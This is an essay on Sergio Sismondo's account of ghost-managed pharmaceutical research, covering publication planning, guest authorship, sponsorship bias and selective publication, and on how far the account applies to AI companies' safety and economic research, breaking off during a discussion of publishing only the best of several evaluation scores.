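# Sergio Sismondo on ghost-managed medical research, and what it warns about research by AI companies

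## How drug companies manage the research on their products

Sergio Sismondo is a professor of philosophy at Queen's University in Ontario who studies how pharmaceutical companies produce and use medical research. He argues that the companies plan, write and place a large share of the published research on their own drugs, while independent academics appear as its authors. He calls the practice ghost management, and his fullest account of it is the book *Ghost-Managed Medicine* (2018). AI companies now carry out and publish much of the research on the safety of their own models, which raises the question of how far his account applies to them.

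Sismondo works in science and technology studies, whose scholars treat scientific knowledge as something people make through laboratory work, writing and persuasion. They also hold that a claim becomes an accepted fact only when enough of the right people take it up, which requires somebody to bring it to them. He wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, according to Carleton University, and has edited one of its main journals, *Social Studies of Science*. This background shows in his work on drugs, where he spends less time asking whether a given paper is true than asking who produced it, who circulated it, and for what purpose.

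Sismondo's interest in the subject began with ghostwriters, professionals who write papers without being named on them. People in medicine were already complaining about them but tended to treat each case as a one-off. Sismondo found this odd, since a large company must have some routine for hiring the writers and telling them what to write. In *Ghost Management* (2007), an article for the journal *PLoS Medicine*, he reported that in six hours of searching the web he had found 23 firms selling this as a service. The trade calls it publication planning, which means deciding which articles to produce from a body of data, and with what messages, authors, journals and dates. He studied the planners themselves in *Ghosts in the machine* (2009), and in the book he went on to the doctors who hear about the research and the patients who take the drugs.

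To see planners at work, Sismondo joined one of their trade associations and signed up for its beginners' workshop. Between 2007 and 2017, he and his research associates went to a number of industry meetings, including five planners' events. An assistant interviewed fourteen doctors who had each earned more than $100,000 from drug companies in a single year. Sismondo also read the trade press and internal company files that lawsuits had made public.

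These sources have different weaknesses. Speakers at trade meetings are selling their services, and Sismondo warns in the book's opening chapter, *Power and Knowledge in Drug Marketing*, that they tend to exaggerate their influence and to describe campaigns as they should go. The court files show what companies actually did, but they cover only companies that were sued. His account is convincing in large part because the two kinds of source agree well.

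### Why ghost management is wider than ghostwriting

Sismondo defines ghost management as a drug company and its agents controlling or shaping several steps in the research, analysis, writing, publication and spread of science. His 2007 definition did not include the spread of science. "Ghost" refers to how few signs readers see of who did the work, and "management" to how the company shapes the message of an article or a whole set of articles.

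A paper can have a ghostwriter without being ghost-managed. Some busy independent research groups hire writers to improve their manuscripts, and Sismondo sees no scientific problem with that in itself. A company could also design a study, run the statistics and pick the journal, but have a professor write the paper. That paper would have no ghostwriter, yet the company would still have made most of the important choices.

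So a paper can name its writer without showing how much its listed authors did. In *Hosts and Guests in the Haunted House*, the book's chapter on authors and journals, Sismondo reproduces the acknowledgements of a paper whose first five authors held university posts and whose last three worked for the drug company GSK. The people thanked for writing, editing and coordination include many who worked directly or indirectly for GSK. A reader can tell that the company did a great deal, but not how much the professors did.

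### From the trial to the doctor's office

Since the 1960s, regulators have required companies to show in controlled trials that a drug works before selling it. Few academic groups can afford trials on that scale, so companies sponsor most drug trials themselves. Sismondo reports in *Data Extraction at the Margins of Health* that they give 70 to 75 per cent of this research to contract research organizations, firms that run trials for a fee. These firms recruit doctors, who recruit patients. They appeal to drug companies in large part because they hand over the data and claim no right to publish them, whereas university researchers tend to think of the data as partly theirs.

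Commercial aims influence a trial from the design stage. The company can choose the rival drug and dose for the comparison, the patients to enrol, how long to follow them, and what will count as success. John LaMattina, a former head of research at Pfizer, has written that every industry trial "always has input from the company's commercial division". He was describing what he saw as sensible management, since trials are very expensive and ought to show a medicine's full value. Sismondo accepts the description and argues that research and marketing are never separate for such a company, even when nobody behaves badly. A trial also builds a market for the drug, because a large one may involve more than a hundred doctors, who are paid to enrol patients and get used to the drug during the trial.

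Company statisticians then analyse the data, and published papers rarely mention them. The person who signs the paper may never see the data. Aubrey Blumsohn, a bone specialist in Britain, ran new tests for Procter & Gamble on old samples from research on its osteoporosis drug, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. The company made him an author on three articles and supplied a writer who, according to an email, was familiar with its "key messages". When the results looked odd and Blumsohn asked for the unblinded data, the company refused. He declined to sign a journal's declaration that he had had full access to the data, and later lost his job after going public. When he saw the data, he found that the company had cut off the analysis where the drug appeared not to work.

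By this stage a publication plan usually exists. Planners like to start two years before launch, or when the large trials begin, or earlier; one seminar leader wanted a team in place "before too much data has gone unpublished". In the book's chapter on planning, *Ghosts in the Machine*, Sismondo quotes a plan that the drug company Wyeth drew up in 2002 for its hormone products. The plan lists what planning involves, with the messages before the data: analysing the market and the competition, setting out the product's expected profile, developing "key communication messages", checking what data are available to support them, and matching audiences to journals and conferences.

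Companies also plan carefully when articles appear. They aim to publish articles on the earliest trials early, so that later articles can cite them, and to have output peak at about the time the drug goes on sale. Sismondo and Nicholson (2009) explain in *Publication Planning 101* that this makes doctors familiar with the product when that familiarity is worth most. A chart from one planners' meeting plotted roughly ninety articles for one imaginary drug. A planner inside a drug company told colleagues that involving people early can turn one manuscript from a major trial programme into eight.

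Planners do not think of themselves as marketers, and Sismondo doesn't dismiss this as hypocrisy. They believe the marketing department would overstate the results if allowed to, and they try to limit it to one seat on the team. One trainer remarked that marketing keeps that seat because "they're probably paying the bill". Restraint also helps planning firms commercially, because they depend on getting papers accepted and editors reject papers that read like advertising. One firm claimed that journals accepted 78 per cent of its manuscripts on first submission.

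Drug companies often give the writing to a medical communication company, a firm that plans, writes and places articles and talks for them. Marilynn Larkin, a medical writer, recalled receiving an outline, references and a list of phrases that the drug company had approved, and having to sign a confidentiality agreement. Reviewers from several of the drug company's departments may comment on each draft, and the writer, who is paid a fee, has no say over the final version.

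The company usually waits until then to settle on its outside authors. A flow chart by one company planner puts that decision fourth, after employees have discussed the data, agreed on tactics and chosen a journal. The company wants a key opinion leader, a respected specialist it engages because colleagues listen to them. A specialist who contributes little is a guest author. One speaker estimated that half of companies show authors only the next-to-last draft, which leaves a busy professor with a polished text, a short deadline and little to add.

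This is hard to reconcile with the authorship rules of most medical journals, which require an author to contribute substantially to the study, help write or revise the text, approve the final version and take responsibility for the whole work. Planners have learned how to get authors to contribute. One advised her audience to send authors questions about particular passages instead of asking for general comments, so that the authors would have to give some input.

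Guest authors get a publication for very little work, probably in a good journal and with more citations than usual. Companies do not normally pay them for authorship, but often provide paid lectures and research support. Flattery also plays a part. In one lawsuit, a planner testified that a specialist had agreed to author a review after seeing an outline that "mostly cited" the specialist's own research. The company gets something it cannot provide itself, a name that readers take to be independent.

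Journals benefit from the arrangement. Large trials attract citations, which raise a journal's standing, and editors who speak at planners' conferences promote their journals with circulation and citation figures. "We love publishing pharma papers – if they're good," one editor told the audience. Some journals sell sponsored supplements, and many sell reprints. The *New England Journal of Medicine* quoted Sismondo $15,974 for 10,000 copies of an eight-page article, and Merck once bought 900,000 copies of an article on its painkiller Vioxx. Companies also have preferences about where to publish. At Forest Laboratories, which sold the antidepressant citalopram, a product manager argued against submitting a paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* because the journal's timing and policies would keep the company from "making hay while the sun shines".

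Sales representatives take the reprints to doctors' offices, and key opinion leaders present the same findings at lunches, dinners and conferences. The idea of opinion leaders goes back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who concluded from a study of the 1940 American presidential election that voters were swayed by influential people in their own circles. In the 1950s Pfizer funded his colleagues' research on how doctors adopted a new antibiotic, and the industry has built on the idea ever since.

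In *Possession*, his chapter on the experts drug companies hire to give talks, Sismondo distinguishes ordinary physicians from researchers. After a training session, a physician typically earns $500 to $1,000 a talk and must use the company's slides unchanged. Researchers get $2,500 or more for important talks and have far more freedom, because their value depends on looking independent. Both also gain status and contacts. Most of those he heard from seem to believe what they say, and hiring people who didn't would be poor business. Merck once calculated that meetings led by such doctors returned almost twice as much on its investment as meetings led by its sales staff.

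### Manuscript PC(2)

Wyeth's files on hormone replacement therapy, made public through litigation, show the middle of this chain almost week by week. The company had hired several medical communication companies to produce articles on its hormone drugs. In 2002 a large study, the Women's Health Initiative, found that a common combined therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and apparently of heart disease. Wyeth titled its next publication plan "Achieving Clarity, Renewing Confidence".

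One article in the programme was labelled PC(2). It reported a two-year trial, performed for Wyeth, that compared the company's new treatment Totelle with an older type of hormone therapy. On 16 August 2002 Jean Wright of Parthenon Publishing, one of the hired firms, emailed a first draft to a group of Wyeth employees. The words "Author: to be determined" appeared under the title.

Three Wyeth employees then commented on the draft. Daniele Spielmann sent comments in December, and Parthenon revised the text by 3 January 2003. Sophie Olivier commented in February, and Parthenon revised it again. Richie Lu sent more comments on the day that revision was finished. The manuscript had no listed author until 2 April, when a tracking report named two medical professors and Spielmann, with the note "Need to contact". By June the listed authors were Bouchard, Addo, Spielmann and the study group, a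 collective name for the doctors who had supplied the patients. In July Parthenon updated the text and then sent it to the outside authors for a final review, which may have been the first time they saw it.

While Wyeth was approving the final version, Addo's name disappeared from the paper. Wright wrote in an email that Addo now had ties to Organon, a rival drug company, and that Spielmann doubted she should stay on the paper. Spielmann later wrote that two Italian authors "agree with the paper and replace ADDO", who had gone "to our competitors". Sismondo could not establish whether anyone ever told Addo that she had been an author or that she had been dropped. The article came out in *Gynecological Endocrinology*, a journal that Parthenon published at the time, and reported that Totelle improved on earlier treatment.

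Sismondo found no sign in the files that the outside authors had changed anything. This doesn't prove they did nothing, since a phone call or a marked-up printout could easily be missing from the files. But the swap is hard to explain if Addo had done work on the paper that deserved credit, because a connection with a competitor would not have undone that work.

### Assemblage marketing

A single article like PC(2) persuades few doctors on its own. Sismondo uses the term assemblage marketing for a company's larger effort to arrange research, articles, experts, patient groups and even ideas about the disease around its drug, until prescribing it seems the obvious thing to do. Medicine suits this strategy because many doctors cannot check the claims they read and have to decide whom to trust. A company that has helped to shape the sources they trust hardly needs to argue with the doctors. In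 the book's last chapter, *Conclusion*, he describes a perfectly tight arrangement as an ideal that companies sometimes approach.

His longest example is the marketing of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, which he regards as an ordinary campaign for an unusually dangerous product. Its maker, Purdue, invited more than 5,000 people to all-expenses-paid conferences on pain, kept about 2,500 doctors on its list of speakers and sponsored over 20,000 educational events. It funded work by the body that accredits American hospitals, and in return got the exclusive right to distribute that body's educational materials on pain. As of 2017, Purdue or its sister companies had paid for all nine of the most cited controlled trials of the drug's active ingredient. A doctor who consulted the accreditor's materials, the leading trials and a colleague who gave talks on pain could have been relying entirely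 on sources funded by Purdue.

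## The drug industry's defence and Sismondo's answer

The drug industry has a serious reply, which is that a critic may know exactly how a company produced an article and still find nothing wrong in it. Pfizer, which bought Wyeth, said in a statement that the critic Adriane Fugh-Berman had not established that any of Wyeth's hormone articles were inaccurate. Sismondo reports this statement in *Ghosts in the Machine*, along with a bolder one from the founder of a medical communication company about a ghostwritten psychiatry textbook. The founder argued that the psychiatrists had checked the book's quality, the writers had made it clear, and for all anyone knew it had saved thousands of lives.

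Professional writers make papers better. One journal editor told a planners' conference that editors can tell which manuscripts had expert help and are grateful for it. Critics concede some of this. In *Interface between authorship, industry and science in the domain of therapeutics*, Healy and Cattell (2003) compared two sets of articles on the same antidepressant, one coordinated by a writing agency and the other not. The new style of authorship worried them, but they concluded that it can produce good articles. Sponsored trials also score at least as well as others on the standard tests of method.

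Outsiders can also misread complicated data. At a planners' conference, a drug company's medical director, whom the book calls Dr McGrath, described amateurs who merged files without matching patients' identity numbers and ended up with "complete garbage". The sponsor then has to check the outside analysis, which takes time and can start disputes that are very hard to settle.

Finally, the industry's defenders say that newer rules have ended the old abuses. Thomas Stossel of Harvard University told *Nature* in 2010 that ghostwriting had happened, "but arguably not often, and probably not recently". Larry Hirsch, then president of the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals, the planners' professional body, had made a similar argument in 2007. He replied to Sismondo's first article on planning that its claims were out of date, and that Sismondo would think differently if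 he came to one of the society's meetings. Sismondo had just been to one, and he writes in *Hosts and Guests in the Haunted House* that it confirmed what he had written.

The same dispute resumed in 2016, when Alastair Matheson, a former planner, argued in the *BMJ* that the industry had rebranded ghostwriting. In a passage that appears in The Publication Plan's *Defining ghostwriting* (2016), he called writers, whether or not they were ghostwriters, one of several ways to build commercial perspectives into academic papers. Weigel (2016) replied for the planners' society in *Medical literature has seen a positive evolution of transparency*, arguing that practice had improved. Sismondo thinks it has changed little. Speakers at the later meetings he and his associates attended talked more about codes and procedures but described the same work. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because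 talks at a trade meeting can't show how often companies still do what the speakers describe.

### Bias without fraud

The philosopher Leemon McHenry, a critic of the industry, has argued that if companies reported their trials honestly, ghostwriting would still involve deception and plagiarism but would not seriously harm knowledge. Pfizer's defence depends on the same idea. Sismondo rejects it because of symmetry, a principle in science and technology studies.

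Sismondo thinks true scientific beliefs need the same kinds of explanation as false ones. People readily explain false beliefs by money, ideology or ambition, but they tend to credit true ones to the evidence alone. No method identifies truths with certainty, and scientists who turn out to be right also had to choose what to study, what to measure and how to describe it. Interests therefore shape true findings as well as false ones, so showing that a paper is accurate does not rule out influence from its sponsor.

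The principle that interests shape all science doesn't by itself explain why drug companies should be singled out. Sismondo answers that their interests are unusually narrow and all favour the same product. University researchers have ambitions too, but these mostly don't depend on one drug doing well. A trial involves many decisions that a competent researcher could reasonably make either way, such as the dose of the rival drug or the length of follow-up. If a company makes nearly all of these decisions and each slightly favours its product, the published literature will favour it too, and an investigator looking for fraud may find none. Such literature can also harm patients without containing a false statement, for instance by persuading doctors that more people have a disorder and need treatment, which exposes more people to side effects.

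In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), Sismondo adds that conflict-of-interest rules are aimed at the wrong target. They are meant for people such as doctors who owe a duty to patients and also take a company's money. He agrees that such conflicts matter, and cites evidence that payments influence what doctors prescribe. But a company that manages research on its own drug is simply acting in its own interest.

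Sismondo compares ghost management to grafting, in which a gardener joins a fruiting branch to the roots of another plant. The company attaches its own research to medical science and draws on the trust independent researchers have earned. A journal will learn very little about the company's role by asking the listed authors about their fees, because the company's staff and contractors made most of the decisions.

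### What sponsorship does to results

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has made the fullest count of the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) brings together 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sismondo co-wrote the 2012 edition. The reviewers express the difference as a risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with a favourable outcome divided by the share of other studies with one. The ratio was 1.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for results on whether the treatment worked, and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for the studies' overall conclusions. (Sismondo's 2021 article prints 1.51 as the upper limit for both, apparently by mistake.) On harms, the reviewers had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made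 a difference.

The review doesn't give the base rate needed to convert the ratio into a number of trials. Suppose that 50 of every 100 independent trials favour the drug. With a ratio of 1.27, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would favour it, with a plausible range of 59 to 69. That would be about 14 more than among the independent trials, and a doctor reading one of the 64 couldn't tell whether it was one of the extra 14.

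The industry is right about the tests of method. Cochrane's reviewers found that sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But if sponsored trials pass the standard tests and still come out more favourable, the tests miss whatever causes the difference. The reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that the way the papers are written contributes to the difference.

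Companies pay for large trials mainly when they expect a drug to work, so they may simply be testing better drugs. The Cochrane comparison can't rule out this innocent explanation. Sismondo argues that there is no reason for independent funding to skew results in any consistent direction, but he is too quick to conclude that the whole difference must be industry bias. The same doubt applies to more recent figures. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials that industry funded alone and 80 per cent of those it funded with others.

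Research on antidepressants avoids the problem by comparing trial results held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with those published in journals. Companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report all their relevant trials to the FDA, so the agency has the results even if they are never published. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve drugs and looked for the matching journal articles. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated this for four newer drugs in an update under the same title.

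| FDA's view of the trial, and its fate in the journals | Older drugs (74 trials) | Newer drugs (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Positive, not published | 1 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable, published as such | 3 | 7 |
| Negative or questionable, published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Negative or questionable, not published | 22 | 6 |

A reader of the journals would have found 51 trials of the older drugs, 48 of them apparently positive (94 per cent). The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51 per cent). The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. Better drugs can't explain this gap, because both sets of results come from the same drugs and patients. The gap doesn't require invented data either, though presenting eleven disappointing trials as successes goes well beyond choosing what to publish.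 The 2008 paper leaves open how much of the blame belongs to sponsors who never submitted articles and how much to journals that rejected them.

The newer trials are the best evidence for the industry's defenders. The later paper found that the share of negative trials published as negative rose from 11 to 47 per cent, and that the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by about half. It found no such bias for the two newest drugs, which the FDA approved in 2013. In the meantime, the leading medical journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 American law had made registration compulsory and called for a public database of results. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major part. They also note that the government has let more than $5 billion in fines go uncollected. Four drugs of one type are also a small sample. Still, Hirsch's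 case looks stronger here than Sismondo allows.

One trial, CIT-MD-18, shows how little a reader can check. Forest Laboratories tested its antidepressant citalopram on 174 children and adolescents, and a packaging error let nine of them see that they were getting the drug. Jon Jureidini, Jay Amsterdam and McHenry, who had served as expert witnesses in a lawsuit and worked from its documents, argue that the trial's rules required Forest to leave those nine out. Without them, the result fell just short of statistical significance. Forest put eight of them back, and the result became significant.

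A hired writer drafted the article before its lead author, the child psychiatrist Karen Wagner, saw it. Forest's publications committee then recommended a short format, partly so the company could avoid mentioning that the secondary measures showed no significant benefit. In the book, Sismondo left it to the courts to decide whether this went beyond ordinary spin, but by 2021 he was citing it as an example of misconduct. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the published article, so Pfizer's challenge to name an inaccuracy is much less convincing when the company holds the data.

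### How much of the literature companies manage

Sismondo estimates in the book, based on the few cases with hard data, that roughly 40 per cent of journal articles mentioning drugs still under patent belong to publication plans. The figure comes from a document that the psychiatrist David Healy gained access to through a lawsuit. The document, dated January 1999, lists 85 manuscripts on the antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft) that a communication company was coordinating for Pfizer. Sismondo searched the medical index Medline for articles from 1998 to 2000 and found 479 with sertraline as a keyword and 211 with it in the title. Eighty-five equals 18 per cent of the first count and 40 per cent of the second.

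The figure of 40 per cent depends on all 85 manuscripts having come out in those three years with the drug's name in the title, which seems unlikely. In the notes to his Mattering Press book, Sismondo says that Healy and Cattell compared 55 managed articles with the rest of the literature. If only those 55 should be counted, the range drops to between 11 and 26 per cent. The share could also be higher, because the list covers only the work that Pfizer ran through one firm, and other firms or Pfizer's own staff may have handled more.

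In 2007 Sismondo wrote more cautiously that companies might manage as many as 40 per cent of the articles on particular drugs during key marketing periods, and that even half of that would be a great deal. The book drops the marketing period and extends the claim to articles that merely mention a drug, which is closer to the count that gave him 18 per cent. It adds that Merck worked on 96 articles about Vioxx before they were published, but doesn't give the total number of articles on Vioxx. Carleton University's *Scientific Capture* presents the Pfizer figure with even less qualification, stating that the company initiated 85 of "only 211" articles and leaving out the 479. The evidence supports the narrower claim that one company managed a substantial part of what doctors could read about one drug at the height of its marketing, but it doesn't support 40 per cent as a general figure.

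*A portrait of commissioned literature* (Bernisson 2026) covers a much larger collection of 29,911 papers that involved paid medical writing. Maud Bernisson, who has written with Sismondo about opioid marketing, found most of them by searching for acknowledgements that mention medical writing. Those papers can't show how often writers go uncredited, because she found them through the credit. Better evidence comes from the 4,784 papers she took from the websites of communication companies and research firms and from lists released in litigation. Only 18 per cent of these acknowledge such a firm. A larger share, 33.6 per cent, list a firm's employee as an author, but one organisation, the Research Triangle Institute, accounts for more than two-thirds of those. Even if no paper does both, nearly half credit the firm neither in the acknowledgements nor in the author list.

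These numbers can't be turned into a share of the medical literature, because papers with hidden writers are mostly missing from the collection and nobody knows how many there are. Not every commissioned paper is ghost-managed, either. Pfizer sponsored about a tenth of the papers, more than any other company, but Bernisson can't tell whether it commissions more of them or is just more open about it.

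### Access to data, disclosure and reform

At the first planners' conference Sismondo attended, a panel ended up debating whether authors should be allowed to see the data behind their own articles. Procter & Gamble had refused to give one panellist, Aubrey Blumsohn, the unblinded data for papers with his name on them. McGrath, who worked for a competitor, spoke for the industry. Besides his warning about amateurs, he argued that nobody can say what "the data" are, since they might be the patients' paper records, the computer files, or the spreadsheets before or after cleaning. Sismondo admires the scepticism of this argument, and scholars have made more careful versions of it. But it fails as an answer to Blumsohn, who specifically wanted to know which samples came from patients on the drug and how long they had taken it.

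The industry's policy at the time let sponsors decide who saw a study's database, and promised investigators a summary of the results. In 2009 the American trade association PhRMA revised its code to promise authors all the data needed to support a publication, but companies still decide what that includes. The data are still rarely available to anyone else. They were available for five of the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

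Sismondo calls partial openness "quasi-transparency", and his example is the GSK paper whose long acknowledgements left the professors' role unclear. He thinks codes of ethics have a similar weakness, because they mainly protect companies and authors from accusations. One seminar leader advised planners to write "communication points" instead of "messages" in their documents, since critics associate messages with marketing. The new wording would satisfy a suspicious reader without changing the article.

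Disclosure can even backfire. In *Conclusion: The Haunted Pharmakon*, Sismondo cites evidence that people who declare a conflict of interest may feel freer to act on it, while others trust them more. An American law that makes companies report their payments to doctors had only a very small effect on total payments. But Sismondo relied on such disclosures for much of his own research, and the antidepressant trials suggest that some kinds of disclosure work better than others. A company that registers a trial commits itself before it knows the result, and somebody else keeps the record, whereas an acknowledgement comes at the end, in words the company can approve.

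Sismondo sorts the possible responses into seven kinds. Patients and doctors can use fewer drugs. Journals can protect the quality of medical information, perhaps by refusing sponsored research altogether. Governments can require more transparency, restrict particular sales practices, or impose financial penalties. He considers legal action perhaps the most promising, because settlements in the United States have often forced companies to separate their commercial and medical departments, though only temporarily.

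His other two proposals are more far-reaching. One is to separate medicine from the industry, for instance by taxing drug companies to pay for trials they don't run. The other is to remake the industry by ending drug patents or moving drug development into national health systems. Sismondo thinks taking trials away from the companies might solve many of the problems he describes, but he sees no sign of the political will to do it.

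## The case that AI companies shape research in similar ways

People who worry about company influence on AI research usually compare it with tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with cigarette makers' funding of health research from the 1950s onwards. The cigarette makers' research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent science. Much of the work was good, but most of it was unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who awarded the money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the danger.

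The Abdallas also looked up who had funded computer science professors at four leading universities. Of the 33 who had written about AI ethics and gave enough information, 19 (58 per cent) had received money directly from a large technology company. The share was also 58 per cent among AI professors in general, so these figures are not evidence that companies were singling out ethicists. The Abdallas don't claim to show intent. Lawsuits had opened the tobacco companies' files, but nothing similar had happened to the technology companies.

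Cigarette and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can cause the same delay, especially when AI companies produce much of the evidence.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) draws on a wider range of industries, covering asbestos, oil, soft drinks and medicine. In its medical example, makers of drugs for irregular heartbeat funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs worked, and the money helped those scientists rise in the field. Nobody had to change their mind or fake a result. Most of the article's evidence about technology, though, concerns social media.

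The drug industry is in some ways a closer match for AI than the tobacco industry is. Cigarette makers mainly wanted people to remain unsure whether smoking was harmful. Drug companies sell products that often work, and they produce much of the large scientific literature they need to sell them.

### Sismondo's steps applied to AI

No published work appears to apply Sismondo's idea of ghost management to AI companies, so the comparison in the table is a new inference from his account of the drug industry. "Documented" means that public evidence shows AI companies doing what the middle column describes. "Partly documented" means that the evidence is second-hand or covers only some of it. "Undocumented" means that no such evidence has come out, as was also true of ghost-managed papers before the lawsuits.

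| Step | Counterpart at an AI company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The company favours research questions and tests that suit its business | Partly documented |
| Data access | The company keeps usage records and internal test results, and outsiders need its permission to see them | Documented |
| Analysis | Staff choose measures or thresholds that flatter the model | Undocumented |
| Choice of what to publish | Managers hold back unwelcome findings, or publish only the best of several scores | Partly documented |
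| Timing | The company delays papers, or issues safety documents after the product | Documented |
| Outside authors | Professors sign papers that the company planned and wrote | Undocumented |
| Spread | The company funds researchers and conferences, and its staff help to run them | Partly documented |

### Which questions companies study

The largest count of what AI companies publish is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.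 They found them in only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'.

The gap is small, but company and university papers differed in which problems they covered. Misinformation came up in about 0.5 per cent of company papers and 1.5 per cent of university papers, while false statements and coding errors came up in 1.6 per cent of company papers and 0.8 per cent of university papers. This is roughly consistent with companies preferring to study faults that annoy their customers over harms to other people, but each figure rests on a few dozen papers at most. The count also leaves out system cards, the reports on tests and risks that companies issue with their models, and some of those discuss persuasion.

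In an earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) examined 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found different gaps. Few or none of the papers dealt with dangers that arise when several AI systems interact, or with systems built to be safe from the start. Delaney and Guest didn't expect the companies' incentives to do much to fill these gaps.

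A company can also steer attention towards other causes of a harm. Coca-Cola has funded a good deal of research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in a Facebook study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm. That example concerns social media, and they offer no equivalent from an AI company.

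Their most striking example of bias in a study's design also comes from social media. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted any result with a p-value below 0.1 as significant. When Meta worked with academics on possible harms around the 2020 American election, the team used a stricter standard that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. One result was a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The correction raised its p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the team did not count it as significant, though it would have met the threshold Meta used in the well-being study.

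The contrast may have an innocent explanation, since correcting for many outcomes is good practice and the two studies asked different questions. But someone who read only one of the papers would not have noticed the contrast.

### Results that stay inside the company

An AI company can see how millions of people use its models, where the models fail, and what its own tests found, while outside researchers mostly see what the company releases. Strauss and colleagues add that academic partnerships usually come with limited access and require the company's approval before publication, a condition similar to the one contract researchers for drug companies face.

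This makes it easy to suppress a finding. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this case and also write that Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google said at the time that she had resigned.

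Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules by 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One scientist could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, under the current rules.

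The reported motive was to keep Google ahead of its competitors, whereas the drug companies Sismondo describes want as many papers as possible around a launch. A rule meant to protect trade secrets could still stop an unflattering paper, but the reports don't show that it has. DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues think competition may be one reason, and DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the developer of a product, Gemini, is probably another.

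Google was also late with a safety document. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". A six-page card appeared three weeks after the release, as Fortune later reported, although Google had promised at an international summit the year before to report publicly on its models' risks. OpenAI had likewise published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after the launch.

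The closest AI case to a drug company shelving a bad trial involves OpenAI's economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a late 2025 *WIRED* report. The *WIRED* report alleged that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

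OpenAI's economists have since set out how they choose their topics in *The "How" and "Why"*, which lists layoffs among the subjects they study and says that they aim to inform the public without overclaiming. It doesn't mention the allegations. In April 2026 the company published *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study of the jobs most at risk. Morningstar reported that the study put 18 per cent of American jobs at "relatively higher risk" in the near term, and that it judged even these more likely to change or grow in number than to disappear. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) added that workers in the most exposed jobs used AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could in theory do. The study itself warns against both "overstating immediate disruption" and understating the long-run effects.

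The study may well be right, but it can't settle the dispute, because a company could publish a reassuring paper either if its data were reassuring or if it had withheld the worrying data. It was easier to check for withheld results in the antidepressant trials because a regulator held the full set, whereas no public body holds a full set of OpenAI's economic research.

In 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers answered that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. The dispute was about what staff may tell people outside the company and did not involve a withheld paper. Still, if staff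 come to think they could lose their jobs for talking to outside evaluators, fewer unpublished findings will reach anyone who could check them.

### The best of several scores

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a company builds ten equally good variants of a model and runs each through the same evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of scores land within 10 points of the true value. If the company tests only one variant and publishes its score, that score will be too high about as often as too low. If it tests all ten and publishes only the top score, that score will usually be too high, because it is the one with the most favorable random error.

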